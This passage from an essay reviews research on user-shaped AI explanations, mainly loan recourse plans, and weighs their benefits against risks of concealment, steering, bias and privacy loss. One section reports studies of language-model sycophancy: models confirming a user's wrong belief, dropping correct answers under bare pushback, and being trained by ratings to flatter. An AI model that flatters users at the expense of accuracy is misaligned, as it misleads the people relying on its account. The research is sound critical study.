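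People who had given input rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, but found the task more mentally demanding. They were not significantly more accurate than the control group, and they followed wrong predictions about as often. Those who had written down their own words tended to do worst, though the differences could be due to chance. They had named only 11 words on average, most of them positive, while those who reacted to highlights had marked about 52 as relevant. With so few words to learn from, the software often greyed out informative ones such as "best". As with recourse, people gave more useful input when they had a concrete proposal to react to.

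In the second experiment, 161 new people gave no input. Their selective highlights came from the majority view of the first experiment's participants who had reacted to highlights. Some of the new participants judged the original 20 reviews, and others judged a random selection. These are the results for the random selection:

| | Ordinary highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
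| Correct predictions followed | 94% | 95% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The middle row can be calculated from the paper's other figures because the model was right on half the reviews. People followed good advice as often as before and bad advice less often, so correct reliance improved. This is probably because the model's mistakes often came from words that people would consider irrelevant. When the model was wrong, greying out those words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

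The improvement did not appear with the original 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues think that set was unrepresentative, because participants in the first experiment made most of their mistakes on just two of them. They may be right, but the evidence for better decisions still comes from one comparison between groups of about 40 people.

In one of Lai and colleagues' two experiments, software used other people's input to select the words in the explanations, and participants made fewer mistakes. In the other, participants gave their own input, which affected their opinions more than their decisions. Self-rated understanding rose in both experiments, but usefulness ratings and mental effort rose only when participants gave their own input. Lai and colleagues attribute the higher usefulness ratings partly to a sense of control. However, the participants who gave input had also practised on ten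 reviews, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

Other people's input may work less well for recourse. Most readers agree that "annoying" is a sign of a negative review, but a panel can't know whether a particular applicant's income can rise. Lai and colleagues make the same point about features that some people can change more easily than others.

### A little control over the output

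*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) is the source of the idea that a little control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, participants with a financial incentive to be accurate chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if they could make only very small changes, and they performed better as a result.

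These participants controlled the forecast, whereas a user who shapes an explanation does not change the model's output. The participants also knew nothing about how the algorithm worked, so the studies could not show whether an explanation would have had the same effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) addresses that question, and its results suggest that tangible control may do more to overcome people's reluctance than showing them how the model works.

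Making people more willing to use an algorithm improves their decisions if the algorithm predicts better than they do, as it did here, but it doesn't help them notice when the algorithm is wrong. If shaping an explanation also makes people more willing to use the algorithm, they could rely more on both its good and bad predictions.

### Giving people the form they prefer

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, tested whether the form of explanation people prefer is the one that helps them. Seventeen participants directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no questions) or a heat map of the scene. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that the explanation for a wrong suggestion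 would mention something irrelevant, such as the radio station.

As a group, participants liked sentences best, then heat maps, then trees. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with heat maps. But about a fifth preferred trees to heat maps, and more than a quarter did as well or better with a form other than sentences. Several people performed worst with their favourite form.

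Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that systems need to adapt to individuals, but 17 people are too few to establish this. Each participant used each form for only three journeys, so one or two lucky turns could decide which form appeared to work best for them. The mismatch is better evidence that we shouldn't assume people choose the form that helps them most.

A later paper from the same research group, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), tested that assumption directly. Sixty people directed the car and said after each junction whether they wanted more explanations of that form. Everyone used a balanced strategy for some journeys and one of four alternatives for others. Three of the alternatives chose the form by preference alone, by past performance alone or at random, and the fourth always used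 sentences.

The balanced strategy predicted which way the participant was about to turn. If the predicted turn was correct, the strategy gave more weight to the participant's preferences. If it was wrong, the strategy gave more weight to the forms they had made fewer mistakes with before.

When the software chose explanations by user preference alone, people gave more positive feedback during the journeys, but they accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the balanced strategy. Afterwards, they tended to say that the balanced strategy had suited their preferences better, though the difference was not significant. They seemed not to mind getting forms of explanation they had rejected as long as they were making progress.

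Personalisation did not clearly beat a good default. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the balanced strategy and always using sentences, although an even split would put only 15 people in each comparison. The balanced strategy also needed the correct route to predict mistakes. A lender doesn't know which of the model's predictions are wrong, so its software couldn't use this method to decide when to override someone's preference.

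The format of an explanation may matter less in other tasks. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants worked with software for Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Explanations improved their performance, understanding and trust with no sign of over-reliance, and all the formats worked about equally well. Where formats work equally well, developers can let people choose one without harming their performance. But each participant saw only one format, so the experiment did not test the effect of letting people choose.

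### Asking questions in conversation

A conversation gives people more control over content, because they can ask whatever they want to know. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people acting as loan officers. For each of ten applications, participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

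The control group saw only the advice. A second group had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes to the application. Two more groups got the same tools through a chatbot with preset options. In one of these groups, the chatbot also asked participants to compare the model's reasons with the three features they had said mattered most to their first decision. The last group typed questions to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, a language model much weaker than today's.

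The researchers measured correct reliance in two ways: how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
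| Chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot using their reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. When people had a correct answer and the AI gave wrong advice, those with no explanation kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 11% for those who talked to the GPT-4 assistant. The gains from following correct advice and the losses from following wrong advice largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Every group was right less often than the 70% they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's advice.

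Using participants' own reasons made no significant difference to their trust or correct reliance compared with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers had hoped that this version, which drew most directly on what each person had said, would prompt people to think more critically.

Conversation did not clearly improve understanding either. The researchers compared the three features each person named with those that counted most in the model. People who used the GPT-4 assistant did worse on this test than the other three groups with explanations, despite spending the most time. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots produced better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant. People with the dashboard or a chatbot did rate the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did. He and colleagues suggest that these people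 had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they thought they understood the model better than they did.

The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. Each person saw ten applications and the AI was right 70% of the time, so each saw only about three pieces of wrong advice. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the experiment. But the drop in correct self-reliance was significant for all four kinds of explanation, so it doesn't depend on the GPT-4 group.

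### When decisions change and ratings don't

In the trial by He and colleagues, people who relied more on the AI also tended to rate it more highly, but reliance and ratings do not always rise together. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical shares as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose shares that people could reasonably put in any order. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the participant's own, and told it to argue for that ranking.

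The AI linked its arguments to age, job, income, household and values for half the participants, and left out these personal details for the other half. The version a person got did not affect which ranking the AI argued for or the evidence it gave about the companies. The experiment also varied whether the AI matched its manner of speaking to the person's personality, but this did not reliably change participants' rankings.

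Linking the arguments to people's lives raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved people further towards the AI's ranking. They noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more. But the researchers detected no change in how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy people thought the AI was, or in how they rated the quality of its answers.

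The software did the personalising in this experiment, and participants could not control it. Because there was no correct ranking, the change cannot be classed as over-reliance or better judgement. The experiment does show how strongly personal information can alter a decision without affecting the usual ratings, so a trial of user-shaped explanations that measured only trust and satisfaction would miss such a change.

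## How user-shaped explanations can mislead or burden people

As with the personalised arguments in Rahman and colleagues' trial, people may have no complaint about a misleading explanation, even when their own answers helped to produce it.

### True plans that hide the reason

The applicant in the loan example lives in a flagged postcode and scores −0.5. With the same income and loan but an unflagged postcode, the score would be +0.5 and the lender would approve, so the rejection depended on the postcode. But the software holds the postcode fixed because the applicant can't easily move. It returns plans to earn more, borrow less or do some of both, all of which would work but leave out the postcode's role in the rejection.

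The applicant will probably conclude that they earned too little or asked for too much. But someone in an unflagged postcode could get the same loan on an income of $40,000, when this applicant needs $60,000. An applicant who knew that might challenge the decision instead of looking for overtime. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that recourse explanations have ethical drawbacks of this general kind, and that explanations should aim at understanding rather than recourse.

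Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much people's judgment of a model depends on which features an explanation mentions. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students' top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender but ignored the other two. As explanations, they wrote three sets of rules that matched the model's output 97% to 99% of the time. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

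| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules that used all four features | 10% |
| Rules that used none of the four | 70% |
| Rules that used the two preferred features but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are very large. The students supplied the information that made the last set of rules so persuasive, and a system that learns which features users consider relevant would collect the same information.

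However, besides leaving things out, these rules could cite the two preferred features, which the model ignored. Rules that did so could match its output only because features are correlated. Similarly, if most people in flagged postcodes rent their homes, a rule saying that the lender refuses renters might fit most of its decisions, even though its formula doesn't include renting. By contrast, the plans that omit the postcode are accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how many people they would mislead.

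One safeguard is to show an unfiltered account of the decision beside the filtered plans. This is easy for the lender's formula. Income added 2.5 to the score, the loan took off 2.0 and the postcode took off 1.0. The same application from an unflagged postcode would have succeeded. For a more complicated model, the software can change one locked feature at a time and rerun the model. This would miss locked features that matter only in combination. It also wouldn't show why the lender flagged the postcode, or whether the flag stands in for ethnicity.

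A lighter safeguard is to grey out the postcode instead of hiding it, as *Selective Explanations* did with irrelevant words, though users can easily overlook a greyed-out line. Where faithfulness is critical, the paper suggests leaving the original explanation unchanged and highlighting the parts the user cares about.

More control for users may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore the bail model with a tool that could answer questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one student trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that applicants should be able to ask about a feature even after locking it.

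### Selecting what people expect to see

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A review cited in *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes the bias as largely unintentional. A system that selects explanations based on what users expect or like could strengthen it.

People judge explanations partly by their expectations. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had people rank six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. In 135 written responses (19.3%), people based their preference on whether an explanation mentioned features they already considered critical or unnecessary. One person said unemployment was the main problem in the loan case and wrote, "There is no other reason that matters."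 Five people in the loan scenario dismissed demographic features such as gender, marriage and age as not useful or relevant. If a lender's model used those features, a system that followed this preference would remove the evidence of discrimination from its explanations.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot gives people true examples but selects them to fit each person's guess. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each example, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to contradict them.

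| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions on choosing (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. Of the 1,000 ordered sets of three even numbers, counting repeats, only eight increase by 2. A random example is therefore 125 times as likely to be 8-10-12 if the rule is "even numbers increasing by 2" than if it is "any even numbers", so someone who thinks the example is random should see it as strong evidence for the narrower rule. But a chatbot that picked 8-10-12 to fit the person's guess would have shown it under either rule, so it is evidence for neither.

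An applicant who believes that income decides everything may ask to see only plans that change income. Each plan then seems to confirm the belief, because the applicant has excluded the plans that don't.

The number puzzle was abstract and had low stakes. The difference in discovery rates between the groups with confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. The confidence figures are also less certain than they look, because 16.1% of people in the group with random examples gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those with confirming examples.

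Studies of AI explanations give more mixed results. The participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often didn't consider the explanations in detail, especially when the AI agreed with them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), where people judged news articles with an AI's help, 35% of comments agreed with the AI's reasoning and only 8% strongly disagreed. The explanations often reinforced people's judgments but led some to reconsider. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested for reinforcement directly by comparing how often people revised their decisions and how their confidence shifted. People mostly kept their first answer whatever they saw, and the study found no strong evidence that explanations with conflicting parts reinforced their beliefs more than other explanations did.

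The people in these three studies received explanations but did not shape them. The first study proposes future work on letting users select which features to explain.

A possible safeguard is to include at least one explanation that the software selects without using the person's answers. The best evidence for this comes from the number puzzle, where random examples led people to discover the answer more than three times as often as confirming examples did. The random examples also made people much less confident, so a developer who judges a system by user satisfaction would have a reason to leave them out.

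### When a language model changes the account

A language model that writes an explanation can alter the statements about the decision model, whereas selection only changes which statements the user sees. If an applicant writes that their income must have been the problem, the reply may confirm this even though their postcode decided the case. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to accommodate a user's views at the expense of accuracy.

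Training can make models more likely to mislead users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts and by 11.0 points on prompts that included a user's belief. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. A system trained on people's ratings of its explanations could therefore learn to flatter them.

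*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's stated opinion enters the model's processing early and biases its later retrieval of an answer. Pushback with no content, such as "Are you sure?", works through different components, which suppress the model's original correct answer. An applicant who merely questions an accurate explanation might therefore receive an inaccurate one.

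Reading the model's reasoning is unlikely to expose the problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, the reasoning and the answers usually became sycophantic together. The average gap between the two was 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% in longer ones. The paper counts this agreement as faithfulness, but reasoning and an answer can agree while both misdescribe what a lender's model did.

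*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models adopt claims attributed to other sources as well as claims made by users. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, models more often agreed with the source. This suggests that separate software should compute the reasons from the lender's model and pass them to the language model as a reliable source. Because language models don't always agree with the source, the applicant should also see the computed figures in a part of the screen that the language model can't edit.

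### Who sets the defaults

A lender has its own interest in what explanation a loan applicant sees. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company helping doctors use its diagnostic tool, from adversarial ones, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A refused loan is adversarial because the applicant might use the explanation to contest the decision.

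The lender can choose from many explanations of the same decision. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Feature attributions also leave room for choice, since four methods gave markedly different scores for the same person and model. In a constructed example, one method shifted almost all the importance from one feature to another when the researchers changed its comparison group. Some software also returns different explanations for the same data and model, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes, so a provider could rerun it and keep the explanation it preferred.

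An applicant who sets limits takes away some of this freedom, but the lender still controls the starting settings. In the loan example, the software treats $10,000 of income as equal to $4,000 of the loan, so it lists earning $10,000 more ahead of borrowing $5,000 less. If the lender made $10,000 of income equal to $6,000 of the loan instead, borrowing $5,000 less would count as the smaller change and come first. A lender that earns more from larger loans would prefer the original setting. Both plans are accurate, but an applicant who accepts the first one would never learn that the order depended on a conversion rate.

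*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that explanations could become dark patterns, which it describes as design tricks that manipulate users into actions they might not otherwise have taken. Chromik and colleagues had already applied the term to explanations and user controls in a 2019 workshop paper, cited in *Nine Potential Pitfalls when Designing Human-AI Co-Creative Systems* (2021). *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) surveys strategies a provider could use to adapt explanations for its own benefit.

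The same harm can arise without bad intent. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses the term in its title for unplanned negative effects, such as unwarranted trust in explanations that contain numbers. The participants who followed an exact set of star ratings and ended up with a slower course plan may have been an example. An applicant can't tell from a plan whether the lender chose its conversion rate to sell larger loans or never thought about it.

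Bordt and colleagues show that a lender could steer applicants, but they don't investigate whether any lender has. They propose that an outside examiner test the model directly. The examiner could submit invented applications, change only the postcode, and see the decision flip, without relying on the lender's description of its model.

That test wouldn't catch a slanted conversion rate, which is part of the explanation software, not the model. The examiner would also need to run invented applicants through that software and compare the plan it shows first with the others it could have shown. One case would prove little, because there is no single correct explanation to compare it with. A pattern would be better evidence, such as first plans that nearly always keep the loan large. Lenders could make the check easier by publishing their default settings.

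### Same record, different limits

Two people with identical records can get different results once a system asks about their limits. Suppose a lender's model scores both applicants −0.5, and one can move to a job that pays $60,000. The other can earn at most $4,000 more and needs to borrow at least $18,000, so the system has no plan to offer them. The model treats both applicants alike, and the difference comes from their circumstances. A system that didn't ask about limits would have told both to earn $10,000 more, which the second applicant can't do.

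Asking applicants for their limits can also create differences between them. An applicant who caps their possible income increase at $4,000 because that was last year's raise, but who could have found a better-paid job, won't be shown a plan that would have worked. *Selective Explanations* points out that the quality of people's input depends on their expertise and time, so those with less of either may benefit less. This adds to the objection that stating limits shifts work onto the applicant. Input from a panel of similar users would save individuals the effort, but a developer could choose an unrepresentative panel, by accident or on purpose.

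Relaxing a negotiable limit helps some of the people who get no plan. Another approach is to change the model. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) adapts adversarial training, which normally makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The adapted training makes it very likely that people who are refused can reverse the decision through reasonably sized changes to features they can realistically modify. It can't guarantee a plan for someone with tighter personal limits.

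Lenders and regulators can also look for unequal recourse across whole groups. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) presents software that summarises the recourse available to an entire population in a few rules, each covering a subgroup. Even if every applicant had locked their postcode, a summary of the lender's formula could show that people in flagged postcodes need $20,000 more income than others for the same loan.

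### Keeping stated limits private

The limits a loan applicant sets on an explanation can reveal personal information, even if the applicant gives no reason for them. A lender that learns someone can't raise their income may suspect that their job is insecure. If it learns that they can't borrow less than $18,000, it knows how badly they need the money and could charge them more.

Meel, Nomeir and colleagues observe in *What If, But Privately* (2025) that research on the privacy of counterfactuals has mostly aimed to protect institutions and rarely considered the user. Their method lets a person find the most similar approved application in a lender's database without revealing their own data. Extended versions also hide which features the person has chosen to keep fixed and how they weight the others.

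In the simplest version, two servers each hold a copy of the database, and the person sends each one a disguised application. Suppose the application contains only an income of $50,000, written as 50. The person picks a secret random number, say 3,000, and adds it once to get 3,050 for the first server and twice to get 6,050 for the second. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock, so any income could have produced either number. Each server calculates the distance from its disguised number to every approved application, and the person combines the two sets of answers to cancel the disguise. Hiding locked features or personal weights requires three or four servers.

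The guarantee holds only if the servers don't share what they receive, so independent organisations would have to run them. A bank that ran both could immediately double 3,050 and subtract 6,050 to recover the income, 50. The search also returns another customer's application instead of the smallest change that would work, and it reveals something about the rest of the database. Meel and colleagues designed some versions to reveal less.

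A refused applicant has already given the bank their data, so the main benefit for them would be hiding the limits they set from the bank. A simpler way to do this is to run the search on the applicant's own device, as GAM Coach does. But the device then needs a copy of the model, which many lenders want to keep secret.

### Plans that stop working

Recommendations can themselves make a plan out of date. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that when many loan applicants act on recommendations, their behaviour can shift the data. Once the lender refits its model to the new data, the refitted model may reject people who did what the old one required.

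Suppose many of the lender's applicants reach $60,000 through temporary overtime but repay no more reliably than before. Income would become a weaker predictor of repayment, and retraining the model might reduce its weight from 0.05 to 0.045. The applicant who now earns $60,000 would score −0.3 instead of 0, and the lender would reject them again.

Counterfactuals can also stop working when one kind of model replaces another, even if applicants' behaviour doesn't change. Bordt and colleagues generated varied counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for a second, although both models had given the person the same decision. *Monetizing Explainable AI* adds that an unscrupulous provider could exploit people's assumption that the model will stay the same.

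A guarantee to honour each plan until a stated date would protect applicants in both cases, but longer guarantees cost the lender more, since it may have to approve people who score as bad risks under its newer model. The cost would be lower if plans relied on changes that improve a person's ability to repay, such as a permanent raise, instead of changes that only improve the score.

### The choices inside a fixed formula

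Defenders of user control can reply that many of these faults exist without it. A developer who marks the postcode as unchangeable removes it from the plans, even if the applicant has said nothing. The decision maker then has to judge what is best for the applicant, which Barocas and colleagues call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". Applicants also had no part in choosing the conversion rate between income and loan size.

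This is a good reply to the objections about concealment, steering and outdated plans, because taking away the applicant's controls would leave all three problems in place and give the lender more freedom to choose what to show. It is weaker where the harm comes from the questions themselves. A fixed formula doesn't take up the applicant's time, collect details of their pay scale or medical bills, or prompt them for opinions that a language model could then agree with.

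The reply also assumes that people notice at least as much about a decision when they shape the explanation as when they don't. Researchers could test this by giving some applicants plans from a fixed formula and others plans that fit limits they set themselves, then asking both groups what decided their case. If applicants who had locked their postcode were less likely to name it, user control would have made the concealment worse.
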